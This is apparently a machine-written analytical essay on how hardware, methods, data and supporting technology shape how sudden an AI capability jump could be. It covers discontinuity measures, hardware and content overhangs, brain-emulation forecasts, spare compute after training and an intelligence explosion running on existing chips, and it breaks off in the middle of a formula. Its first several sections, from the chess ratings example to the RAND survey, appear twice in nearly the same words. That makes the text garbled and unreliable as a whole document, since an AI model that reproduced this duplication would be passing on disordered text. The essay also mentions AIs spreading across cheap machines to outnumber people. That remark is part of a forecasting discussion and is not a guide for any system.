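# How limits in hardware, data and supporting technology affect how sudden an AI capability jump could be

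## What counts as a sudden jump, and which inputs AI progress needs

Progress in artificial intelligence depends on several inputs: computer chips, methods for building and training models, training data, and the equipment that powers the models and connects them to the world. These inputs grow at different speeds. If one is missing, the others can grow for years with little visible effect on what AI systems can do. How large and how fast a change follows when the missing input arrives is an open question. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives a practical reason to care (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans in every area). A large enough jump could give one party a decisive strategic advantage, or make a single deployment of a single system the event that matters.

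Suppose AI could do original chemistry research, but only with a training technique that takes ten years to find. Chips would improve during the search. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023. If that rate continued for ten years, whoever found the technique could run it with about 54 times as much computing power as the same money would have bought at the start. The technique might be so inefficient that it needs all this computing power just to be usable. Or it might have worked in the first year, in which case the extra computing power could make the AI much better than human chemists within weeks. People would call the second outcome sudden, but they could mean at least three different things by the word.

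### Discontinuity, short takeoff, surprise

A discontinuity is a jump above an earlier trend. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, measures such a jump in years: how long would progress at the previous rate have taken to deliver the same improvement? AI Impacts (2019) sets out the calculation:

size of the jump = (improvement since the last record ÷ average yearly improvement before it) − years since the last record

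A jump of ten or more years of progress counts as "substantial", and one of a hundred or more as "large". The researchers use their judgment to choose the trend line, including whether it is straight or exponential and when it starts. They call a jump "robust" only if it clearly departs from a well-established trend.

Computer chess gives a small example. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rated programs on the Elo scale by having them play one another. Its top rating rose 303 points in a year, from 2,935 at the end of 2007 to 3,238 at the end of 2008. The top rating had risen about 57 points a year since 1984, so the jump equaled a little over five years of earlier progress, or a little over four after subtracting the year that passed. AI Impacts has published both figures. Its general page gives "a bit over five years" and dates the jump to 2007, while *Historic trends in chess AI*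 gives four years and dates it to 2008. The subtraction would explain the difference in size. Either way, the jump falls below the ten-year bar, and AI Impacts mentions it mainly because the rest of the curve is so regular.

That jump came when the Association moved some programs to a much faster machine just as a new program, Deep Rybka 3, overtook its predecessor. Rating lists that kept their old hardware also jumped, but by roughly 120 points less. The average program on the Swedish list gained 120 points at the time too. So the new machine probably accounts for about 120 of the 303 points, and the better program for the rest.

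Subtracting elapsed years gives an odd result for the missing chemistry method. If AI's ability in chemistry stood still for ten years and then gained exactly ten years of progress at the old rate in one day, the discontinuity would be zero. AI Impacts explicitly accepts this result for a standstill of a hundred years. By this measure, pent-up hardware produces a discontinuity only if it lifts ability above the old trend line. That seems reasonable for studying historical trends, but less so for judging how sudden the change would be for people living through it.

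A faster trend isn't a discontinuity either. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* shows that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. The best score has climbed in a straight line since the slope changed.

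Large jumps do happen. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, examined 37 technological trends and found ten events that clearly added more than a century of progress at once, including the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph. Her group looked for abrupt cases, though, so such jumps must be less common among technologies in general.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human experts, and a "short takeoff" is one that takes little calendar time. Authors define the start and end of takeoff differently. Tom Davidson's report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate all of them. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) instead forecasts a series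 of milestones, from the full automation of coding to superintelligence, which it defines as AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task.

A discontinuity can occur even when AI takes decades to cross the human range. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates, using rough early ratings, that the climb from beginner to superhuman play took about 49 years, from 1957 to 2006. The jump described above came two years after that climb ended, so it didn't affect its length. Progress can also be fast without a discontinuity. If AI systems improve AI systems, each generation a little faster than the last, the whole run could be over in months. AI Impacts points out that such a feedback loop "would not strictly be a discontinuity", since no single step departs much from the one before.

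Surprise depends on what observers expect, so it can vary independently of the other two. The first intercontinental ballistic missile, which the Soviet Union tested in August 1957, cut the time to send a weapon between Moscow and New York from around 14 hours to around 24 minutes, a discontinuity equal to hundreds of years of progress at the previous rate. But a ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it can cross an ocean only if it starts out extremely fast. As Grace explains, anyone who saw rocket speeds growing faster than aircraft speeds could have forecast that the record would jump as soon as rockets had the range.

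Experts can also be surprised when the underlying trends have not changed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction and review, cites two surveys of AI researchers taken a year apart. Between the two surveys, the median forecast for when machines will outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Over the same period, the computation behind the largest language models kept growing at about the same exponential rate. I would not put much weight on the 13-year shift, because the report also notes that the framing of the question can change such answers by ten to fifteen years.

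## What counts as a sudden jump, and which inputs AI progress needs

Progress in artificial intelligence depends on computer chips, methods for building and training models, training data, and the equipment that powers a model and connects it to the world. These inputs grow at different speeds. If one is missing, the others can grow for years with little visible effect on what AI systems can do. It is unclear how much those abilities will change, and how quickly, when the missing input arrives. This matters because, according to AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans in all areas), a large enough jump could give one party a decisive strategic advantage, or make a single deployment of a single system the event that matters.

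Suppose that AI could do original research in chemistry, but only with a training technique that nobody has found, and that finding it takes ten years. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023. If that rate held for the ten years, whoever found the technique could run it with about 54 times as much computing power as the same money would have bought at the start. The technique might need so much computing power that this increase only makes it usable. Or it might have worked from the start, and the extra computing power might now take AI well past human chemists within weeks. Most people would call the second outcome sudden, but they could mean at least three different things by the word.

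### Discontinuity, short takeoff, surprise

A discontinuity is a jump above an earlier trend. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, measures such a jump in years: how long would progress at the previous rate have taken to deliver the same improvement? AI Impacts (2019) sets out the calculation:

size of the jump = (improvement since the last record ÷ average yearly improvement before it) − years since the last record

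A jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate counts as "substantial", and one equal to a hundred or more counts as "large". The researchers use their judgment to choose the trend line, including whether it is straight or exponential and when it starts. They call a jump "robust" only if it clearly departs from an established trend.

Computer chess gives a small example. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rated programs by having them play one another, using the Elo scale that human players also use. Its top program scored 2,935 points at the end of 2007 and 3,238 a year later, a gain of 303. The leaders had gained about 57 points a year since 1984, so the jump was worth a little over five years of earlier progress, or a little over four after subtracting the year that passed. AI Impacts has published both figures. Its general page gives "a bit over five years" and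 dates the jump to 2007, while its *Historic trends in chess AI* gives four years and dates it to 2008. The subtraction would explain the difference in size. Either way, the jump falls below the ten-year threshold, and AI Impacts mentions it mainly because the rest of the curve is so regular.

Two inputs changed at once in that jump. The Association moved some programs to a much faster machine just as a new program, Deep Rybka 3, overtook its predecessor. Rating lists that had kept their old hardware also jumped, but by roughly 120 points less, which is also how much the average program on the Swedish list gained at the time. So the new machine probably accounts for about 120 of the 303 points and the better program for the rest.

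If AI's ability in chemistry stood still for ten years because a method was missing, then gained in one day exactly the ten years of progress that the old trend predicted, the discontinuity would be zero, because this measure subtracts the years that have passed. AI Impacts explicitly accepts this result for a standstill of a hundred years. Hardware that accumulated during the standstill therefore produces a discontinuity only if it raises ability above the level the old trend would have reached by then. The measure seems suited to studying historical trends, but less suited to describing how sudden the change would be for people living through it.

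A faster trend isn't necessarily a discontinuity either. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* tracks the best score on its Capabilities Index, a general measure of what models can do. That score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer) appeared in September 2024. The rate for models without reasoning training is 6 points a year.

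Large jumps do happen. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, examined 37 technological trends and found ten events that clearly added more than a century of progress at once, including the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph. Her group deliberately looked for abrupt cases, though, so such jumps are probably less common among technologies in general.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research work to far exceeding human experts, and a "short takeoff" is one that takes little calendar time. Authors define the start and end of this period differently. Tom Davidson, in a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate all of them. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*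 (2025) instead forecasts a series of milestones, from the full automation of coding to superintelligence, which it defines as AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task.

A discontinuity can occur even when AI takes decades to cross the human range. Using rough early ratings, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the climb from beginner to superhuman play at about 49 years, from 1957 to 2006. The jump to Deep Rybka 3 came two years later, so it didn't affect the length of the climb. Progress could also be very fast overall without a discontinuity, for example if AI systems improved AI systems, each generation a little faster than the last. AI Impacts points out that such a feedback loop "would not strictly be a discontinuity", since no single step departs much from the one before.

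Surprise depends on the observer, and it can occur with or without either of the other two. The first intercontinental ballistic missile, which the Soviet Union tested in August 1957, cut the time to send a weapon between Moscow and New York from around 14 hours to around 24 minutes. That was a jump of hundreds of years on the trend for crossing the Atlantic. But a ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it can cross an ocean only if it starts out extremely fast. Grace explains that anyone who saw rocket speeds growing faster than aircraft speeds could have forecast that the record would jump as soon as rockets had the range.

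Experts can also revise their expectations sharply while the underlying trends continue much as before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted by language models under human direction and review, cites two surveys of AI researchers conducted a year apart. Between the surveys, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047. Meanwhile, the compute behind the largest language models kept growing at about the same exponential rate. The 13-year figure is uncertain, since the report also notes that the framing of the question can shift such answers by 10 to 15 years.

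### The inputs

Compute means computing work or capacity. Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and the capacity in operations per second. AI uses compute in three ways.

Training compute is the computation used to adjust a model's internal numbers until it performs well. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Inference compute, which is used to run the finished model, limits how many copies can work at once and how long each can spend on a problem. Researchers also need compute for experiments, because they can't tell on paper which ideas will work. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, on innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Other innovations help more at large scale.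 *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, a memory-saving design from 2019 that brought little benefit to the small models of its day but became important as models grew.

AI Impacts tends to think that finding a design takes much more compute than training it, and that training takes much more than running the trained system. If so, a field with enough compute to find a method also has enough to run a great many copies of the resulting system, which is one way a jump could happen.

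Methods are algorithms, model designs and training techniques. Changes of method include the field's move around 2017 to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the training of reasoning models. Many sources call methods "software" and include data in the term. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* groups algorithms, data quality and training techniques because all three let a model reach the same ability with less computation.

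Data is a separate input here because a laboratory that lacks data needs different remedies from one that lacks ideas. It includes text, images and the practice environments in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score. In an Epoch AI essay on the least understood driver of AI progress, Anson Ho suspects that better data explains most of what the field has been calling algorithmic progress. As evidence, he notes that Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data-related costs.

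Supporting technology covers everything else a chip needs to be useful. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging (the step that joins processor and memory into one unit) limited the production of AI chips in 2025, rather than the processors themselves. Networks let thousands of chips share one training run. Supplying power requires construction. The largest data centres are approaching a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, and Epoch AI estimates that one takes about two years to build. Sensors and robots let a system observe and act on physical things, so an AI chemist without laboratory equipment could propose reactions but not run them.

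"Cybernetic bottleneck", which is not a standard term, here means a limit in the data, feedback, sensing and physical control through which an AI learns and acts. The name comes from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and feedback in machines and living things. The term covers all of the data input but only part of supporting technology. For example, it includes a shortage of robots or test results but not a shortage of electricity.

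### Bottleneck, overhang and effective compute

A bottleneck is the input whose shortage currently limits progress, so adding more of the other inputs helps little. An overhang is a surplus of one input that present AI cannot use until another input arrives or a restriction ends. The usual kind is a hardware overhang, which *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* defines as the state in which "sufficient compute is available, but the algorithms are suboptimal."

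Early aviation had both a bottleneck and an overhang. The bottleneck was range. Before 1919 no aeroplane could fly the 1,600 or so miles needed to cross the Atlantic in one hop, so ships held the transatlantic speed record even as aeroplanes got faster. That growing speed was the overhang. When Alcock and Brown made the first non-stop crossing, in about 16 hours, they averaged around four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace calculates that, with enough range, the Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane, which had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, would have beaten the trend for ships by only about six years, too little to count as a substantial discontinuity.

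Effective compute combines hardware and methods in one measure by multiplying the compute spent by the efficiency gain from better methods. If a new technique reaches the old result with a third of the compute, the gain is three, and a training run of 10^25 FLOP is equivalent to one of 3 × 10^25 FLOP with the old methods. This assumes that the technique helps small and large runs equally, which Epoch AI doubts for some of the most important techniques. When the gain grows with scale, the contributions of hardware and methods are harder to separate.

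### How fast each input grows

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models (the most advanced of their time) has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6. Its breakdown of growth since 2018 shows performance per chip rising by a factor of 1.41 a year, the number of chips in a run by 1.69 and the length of a run by 1.53. Because these factors multiply, their shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale. Better chips account for only about 27 percent of the growth, while more chips and longer runs, which both cost money, account for about 41 and 33 percent.

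Cost data are consistent with this. Training costs have grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, according to Epoch AI. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the remaining factor of about 1.4 must come from more compute per dollar. That is close to the measured 1.49 a year for chip performance per dollar, though the periods don't quite match.

The performance per dollar of AI chips was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Epoch AI's interval for the yearly gain is 36 to 66 percent. Growth from longer training runs is limited, because a run of more than about nine months isn't worth its cost, and Epoch AI expects frontier systems to reach that length around 2027. The computing power of the largest runs grows fivefold a year, but the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5 times a year, down from roughly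 6 times in 2023. Unless chip supply speeds up, the largest runs can keep growing at that rate only by taking an ever larger share of it.

Among the supporting technologies, the total memory bandwidth of AI chips (how fast they can move data in and out of memory) has grown by a factor of 4.1 per year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI's dashboard of trends doesn't list a comparable growth rate for sensors or robots.

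There is no agreed figure for how fast methods improve, measured as the factor by which the training compute needed for a given ability falls each year. The error bars in Epoch AI's collection of studies run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Ho's own guess is 10 times a year, including data, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50, and he adds that this guess could easily change. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models on a single scale even if they took different tests, has a main estimate of 6. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its much higher figure by tracking how little compute later models need to match an ability that other models already have. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds about 3 times a year, but for the cost of running models, after removing the fall in hardware prices.

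Some of this spread comes from different definitions, and much of it comes from limited data. Outsiders often don't know how much compute a company used, and tests become too easy before they can show a long trend. Comparing a single pair of models can therefore give an absurd result. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated to a year, that is an efficiency gain of 5^12, or more than 200 million times. Even plausible estimates differ widely. With training compute growing 5 times a year, effective compute grows 15 times a year if methods improve threefold, and 50 times if they improve tenfold, as Ho guesses.

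## Why the last input to arrive sets the size of the jump

When the last input needed for human-level AI becomes good enough, the others may have been ready for years. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) uses this observation to argue about how abrupt the arrival of human-level AI would be. In the paper, "singularity" means an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems at an accelerating pace, and "software" corresponds to methods.

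### Shulman and Sandberg's argument

Several AI researchers had forecast human-level AI from Moore's law, the observation that computing power per dollar doubles about every 18 months. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of a talk that he and Shulman gave that October, breaks the forecast into premises:

1. By about 2040, processors as powerful as a human brain will be cheap.
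2. Within 30 years of that, cheap processors will lead to human-level AI.
3. Human-level AI will lead to an intelligence explosion, which should therefore come by about 2070.

Sandberg thought the first premise "pretty plausible" and the third moderately so, partly because people could copy a skilled AI and run it fast. Critics usually attack the second, since a powerful machine is little help to someone who doesn't know how to program it. They had some support from the record between 1970 and 2010, when hardware capacity grew a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. Shulman and Sandberg suspected a serial bottleneck, because the necessary ideas are rare and researchers often can't move on until they have the results of the last experiment. So 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000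 working for ten, although the total labour is the same.

Their own argument compares what happens if the second premise is true with what happens if it is false, so it doesn't depend on whether the premise is true. They assume that an AI's effective intelligence is proportional to the hardware it gets, whether the owner uses that hardware for more copies, faster copies or one more powerful system.

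If hardware arrives last, researchers already know how to build human-level AI and are waiting for a machine that can run it. They will build it as soon as anyone can afford to, so the first system will use nearly all the computing power that a leading project can buy, leaving little for a second copy. The number of copies can then grow only as people make more hardware, so the intelligence explosion begins at roughly the pace of Moore's law. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes the same case, in which the first powerful AI is very expensive and therefore stays rare.

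If methods arrive last, hardware passes the necessary level and keeps improving while researchers search for the missing idea. When they find it, they can run many copies of the resulting AI, or a few very fast ones, on existing machines, so the intelligence explosion can be rapid from the start.

Someone optimistic about methods should therefore expect human-level AI to come early and its effects to build up gradually, while a pessimist should expect it to come late and suddenly. Sandberg concluded that "it is hard to coherently argue for a late but smooth singularity", and took this as a reason to think an early arrival would be safer.

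This conclusion holds only if hardware keeps improving. If Moore's law stalled for decades, AI could arrive late because the hardware did, and in that case no hardware surplus would have built up.

### How large the surplus could be

A simple ratio expresses the argument:

jump factor = available compute ÷ compute that one system needs

A factor of 1 means that the first system uses all of its owner's hardware. Suppose that a project's budget becomes large enough to run one human-level system, but the methods for building it arrive 20 years later. If the computing power that a budget buys doubles every 18 months, it doubles about 13.3 times in those 20 years, and the same budget then runs 2^13.3, or about 10,000, copies. A ten-year delay would give about 100. The result is sensitive to the growth rate. At the slightly slower rate of 49 percent a year that Epoch AI measures for AI chips, a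 20-year delay would give about 2,900 copies.

The owner could also run 100 copies at 100 times human speed, if the computation splits well across many processors. Neither arrangement guarantees 10,000 times as many discoveries, because copies may duplicate one another's work or wait for experiments that take the same time no matter how fast the copies think.

The size of the jump also depends on which hardware counts as available. A project can use what it owns, rent more within days, or perhaps take over machines that were doing something else. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) seem to mean all the world's hardware when they describe, in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, a "computing overhang" in which AIs spread across cheap machines and quickly outnumber people. For a project with a fixed budget, going from one copy to eight billion takes about 33 doublings, or 49 years under Moore's law. With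 access to a thousand times as much hardware as its budget buys, the project would need about 34 years. So to run more AIs than there are people, a project must either wait a very long time for methods or get access to far more hardware than it owns.

### Brain emulation as a case with three inputs

Whole brain emulation means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run a working model of it on a computer. The technology doesn't exist, but it is a useful example because its inputs are easier to list than those of AI. In the roadmap *Whole brain emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) thought it could be achieved by extending the technologies of the time, but they did not think this was true of AI. An emulation needs a scanner, enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a model, and a computer that can run the model.

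Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimated when all three might be ready. A Monte Carlo model draws uncertain quantities at random, many times over, and counts the outcomes. In each of 100,000 scenarios Sandberg's program picked a level of detail for the emulation, a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a future path for computing power. It also picked a date within 30 years for the start of serious research. Scanning then took around ten years, while the time for neuroscience varied much more widely, since nobody knows how hard the problem is. The first emulation appears when the slowest of the three inputs is ready:

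arrival date = latest of (hardware date, scanning date, neuroscience date)

Half of the scenarios that produced an emulation did so before 2064, and the middle half did so between 2053 and 2080. In a fifth of all scenarios, hardware never became good enough. Hardware was the last input to arrive in 56 percent of scenarios, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent.

Sandberg also calculated the "overshoot", the number of emulations $1 million could run on the day the first one became possible. If hardware arrives last, the model's assumptions keep this number between 0.001 and 1, because the project can only just afford one emulation on a budget of $1 million to $1 billion. If scanning or neuroscience arrives last, the overshoot has no such ceiling. Typical overshoots were below 1,000, but the top quarter reached several billion and the top tenth reached 10^16.

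The largest of these numbers reflect the model's assumptions more than facts about brains. For the year 2100, the model's 90 percent interval for computing power per dollar spans about 37 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). An extreme overshoot occurs when computing power follows one of the highest paths, the brain turns out to be simple to model, and the necessary neuroscience comes late. Sandberg says it is unclear how plausible such scenarios are, and calls the model's inputs largely his own guesses.

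The shares also depend on which historical data Sandberg uses. With an older dataset on computer performance, neuroscience arrives last in 51 percent of scenarios and hardware in 32 percent. In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, the economist Robin Hanson objected that an earlier version based on that dataset used an S-shaped curve for computing power, which makes the cost of computing approach a permanent floor by about 2040.

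The 2014 version includes a variant without a floor, in which computing power grows exponentially for ever. Growth in this variant follows the slower long-run trend rather than the faster one after 2000, so hardware takes much longer to become good enough. The median arrival moves to 2115, hardware is generally the last input, and overshoots are mild. The result is a late but smooth arrival, in a model by one of the two people who had found such an arrival hard to defend. The 2010 argument assumed that hardware would become cheap within decades, so this result doesn't refute it, but it does show how much the argument depends on that assumption.

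Drawing on Nick Bostrom's discussion of emulation, *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* notes that the order of arrival also affects how much warning people get. If only hardware is missing, researchers can emulate small animals first and work upwards while everyone watches. They would have plenty of intermediate steps, since *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) covers species ranging from a worm with 300 neurons to humans with 86 billion. If neuroscience is missing, the breakthrough could come after a long period in which the field seemed to be making no progress and most people had stopped paying attention.

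Only some surpluses multiply the number of emulations. If hardware is late, laboratories may have collected excellent scans and models, but they can't run more emulations than the hardware allows. If scanning is late, a single good scan is enough to fill all the available computers with copies of the same person. Sandberg also mentions that a few brains might serve as templates for a great many emulations.

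### Bostrom's hardware and content overhangs

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) applies the idea to AI in general. *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on the book, summarises the growth rate of a system's intelligence as the effort put into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", which is how hard the system is to improve. An overhang temporarily lowers recalcitrance because the next improvements are already available.

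Bostrom describes three such surpluses. The first is hardware. A project that reaches human-level AI may be able to buy or rent enough machines to scale the AI up by several orders of magnitude. The second, which he considers possible but perhaps less likely, is a stock of algorithmic improvements that people have already designed. The third is content, meaning the books, websites and other material people have already produced. An AI that learned to read as well as a person could read the internet at machine speed and might become far more capable.

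A participant in the reading group asked why a human-level AI that reads very fast wouldn't already have read most of the internet on its way to human level. This objection has held up well, at least for language models, because developers train them on enormous amounts of text long before the models can do most human work. Meta, for example, trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Most of the content overhang Bostrom had in mind seems to have disappeared before any AI reached the level at which he expected it to matter. Content that nobody has collected, or that developers can't legally use, might still make up a smaller overhang.

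The same participant similarly argued that if more hardware is cheap and makes AI better, developers will already be using a lot of it. A hardware surplus is much more likely if a small group builds the first human-level AI on a few ordinary computers, because a million dollars would then buy thousands of times more hardware. Bostrom allowed that the first such system might instead come from a large project on expensive supercomputers, which nobody could scale up cheaply.

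AI development today looks more like the large project. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, the hardware for the second phase of xAI's Colossus cluster cost nearly $10 billion. A cluster a thousand times larger would cost at least a thousand times as much, or about $10 trillion, and investors would have to commit the money without knowing whether the result would justify it. An unexpected success might persuade them to spend more, but the data centres would still take time to build.

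### If methods improve gradually

The compute that human-level AI needs depends on the method, though Shulman and Sandberg treat it as a fixed amount that hardware passes at some date. Better methods usually reach the same ability with less compute, so the requirement falls over time while the compute that people can afford rises. If both change gradually, someone builds the first human-level system when the requirement equals what the best-funded project can afford. The jump factor is then 1, even if this happens very late.

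Probably the most serious problem with the claim that a late arrival must be sudden is that AI could also be late because methods improve slowly but steadily. In that case, its arrival could be smooth, because the existing methods would always need more hardware than anyone has, so hardware wouldn't pile up unused.

The number of copies could still rise quickly after the crossing. If methods keep cutting the cost of running models about threefold a year, as *The Price of Progress* found, and compute per dollar grows by 49 percent a year, a fixed budget runs about 4.5 times as many copies each year. A budget that supports one copy at the crossing would support 20 after two years and 10,000 after a little over six. This is much faster than Moore's law alone, the pace Shulman and Sandberg expected at the start of a hardware-limited explosion, but the increase would still take years.

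Six years may also be too long an estimate if the first systems can work on AI research themselves. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes a hypothetical AI that takes up a significant fraction of the world's computing power but might still be smart enough to discover algorithms and chip designs that soon make room for a thousand faster AIs. To show how much efficiency could improve, the page notes that a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a human uses about as much as a large light bulb. The comparison suggests that a first system which uses all the available compute might not do so for long, though it doesn't show how quickly anyone could close the gap.

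Defenders of the original argument can reply that methods don't always improve gradually. Perhaps the right algorithm differs so much from earlier ones that it doesn't work at all until someone has the whole idea. A conceptual breakthrough would then lower the compute requirement in one step, and hardware that was insufficient the day before would be more than enough.

The reply is correct as far as it goes, and it also limits how large the jump can be. Before the breakthrough there is a shortfall, because the old methods need more compute than anyone can afford. The new method has to make up this shortfall before any surplus appears:

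jump factor = efficiency gain from the new method ÷ shortfall before it

If the old methods need ten times as much compute as the largest project has, a method that is 1,000 times as efficient gives 100 copies. A method that is ten times as efficient gives one copy, and one that is five times as efficient gives none, though it reduces the shortfall. Before the jump, the old methods always need at least as much compute as the project has, so the number of copies can't exceed the efficiency gain. Getting 10,000 copies at once would require a method at least 10,000 times as efficient as the one it replaces.

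If no amount of compute could have brought the old methods to human level, the shortfall is infinite and the limit disappears. The size of the jump then depends only on how long hardware has been good enough for the new method. Shulman and Sandberg seem to be thinking of this case, since Sandberg writes of insights and experiments that finally fit together after a long period of disappointment.

A participant in *Superintelligence 6* suggested a separate key algorithm as a possible reply, but immediately added that the sudden step in methods would then need its own explanation. A surplus of hardware can't explain that step. According to another comment there, a last key insight is conceivable but seems rarely to make a large difference once everything else is in place. Grace's historical survey shows that large jumps in technology do happen, though probably not often. A forecast of a large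 jump should therefore identify which step in methods would cause it and explain why half-working versions wouldn't appear first.

### Spare compute after training

Training a current model takes far more computing power than running a single copy, and the same hardware is free to run copies once training ends (see the page on If Anyone Builds It). There can therefore be a surplus even if hardware arrives last, contrary to the other half of the 2010 argument, which would be right if running an AI took most of the computing power.

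How many copies could it run? The following calculation rests on three assumptions:

- Training takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about as much as Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.
- The run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds.
- One copy at human speed needs 10^15 operations per second.

Dividing the first number by the second gives the cluster's sustained speed, about 5.8 × 10^19 operations per second. Dividing that speed by the third gives about 58,000 copies. Moore's law would take almost 24 years to produce a surplus of that size. So even if human-level AI arrives as soon as someone can afford to train it, its owner may have as much spare compute for running it as in Shulman and Sandberg's sudden case.

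The assumption about a single copy is by far the least certain. AI Impacts once estimated that the human brain performs between 1 and 34 × 10^16 operations per second, using the speed of communication within the brain as a proxy. At the other extreme, a language model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) needs only about 6 × 10^12 operations per second to write 40 tokens a second. The same cluster gives very different results for each:

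| Compute for one copy (operations per second) | Basis | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^12 | 70-billion-parameter language model | about 10 million |
| 10^15 | the assumption above | 58,000 |
| 10^16 | AI Impacts, low brain estimate | 5,800 |
| 3.4 × 10^17 | AI Impacts, high brain estimate | 170 |

The length of the run matters less. If the same training took nine months instead of 100 days, the cluster would be smaller and could run about 21,000 copies at 10^15 operations per second. All these figures assume the cluster runs models as efficiently as it trains them, but memory limits might prevent that.

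*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a post from April 2024, uses actual hardware to calculate how many copies of a model could run on the cluster that trained it. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 24,000 graphics processors, each of which could generate around 2,000 tokens a second when running the finished model. At 40 tokens a second per copy, the cluster could run 1.2 million copies at once. The post's weakest assumption is that a human-level model would have a similar ratio of training hardware to running hardware, because such a model might need much more compute than Llama 3 for each step of its work.

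The owner can use the surplus compute to run the model, but not to train a much larger one. *Taboo "compute overhang"* notes that people use the term in several senses, and recommends avoiding it or defining it each time. The post suggests one possible standard definition, which is the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. By that definition, the cluster in the example has no overhang, because the training run needed all of it.

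Running a large number of copies also doesn't make the arrival sudden on its own, because the developer could have run tens of thousands of copies of the previous model too. If the new model is only slightly better, the change is from many nearly human-level workers to many human-level ones, which is much less abrupt than a change from none to many. The change is sudden only if the new model is much more capable than the last, or if a small gain makes a large practical difference, for example because the copies no longer need people to correct their mistakes.

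People who commented on the 2024 post also questioned how much the copies would add. One of them pointed out that eight billion human intelligences already exist, so a million more would need some advantage. The post's answer is that identical copies can share what they learn, because after the developer retrains one copy on new material, every other copy can use the result. The critics replied that identical copies would also share blind spots.

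A collective of weaker models might reach human level before any single model does. The post lists this as a counterpoint to its own argument, because such a collective would use up part of the surplus. If 1,000 cooperating copies were needed to do the work of one skilled person, the cluster in the example could replace only 58 people at first. Reasoning models, which appeared in late 2024, get better results by spending more compute on each problem, though another commenter had thought earlier that year that combining many calls to a model brought only small improvements. If the first human-level systems work like reasoning models, each copy will need far more than the minimum compute, and the surplus after training will be smaller.

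## How far better methods can replace computing power

A company with tens of thousands of copies of a human-level AI would probably assign many of them to AI research, and each more efficient method they found would let the same chips run more copies. Many authors call this a software intelligence explosion if it can sustain an intelligence explosion without new hardware. The size of such an explosion depends on how much a growing workforce can achieve with a fixed amount of compute for experiments.

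Researchers can save some compute by designing better experiments, running them on smaller models and stopping the unpromising ones early. But they still have to run some experiments, so at some point extra researchers may have little to do except wait for results.

### The production function

Economists describe trade-offs of this kind with a production function, a formula for the output that a given mix of inputs yields. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply a standard one to AI research:

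F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

- F is the effective research effort.
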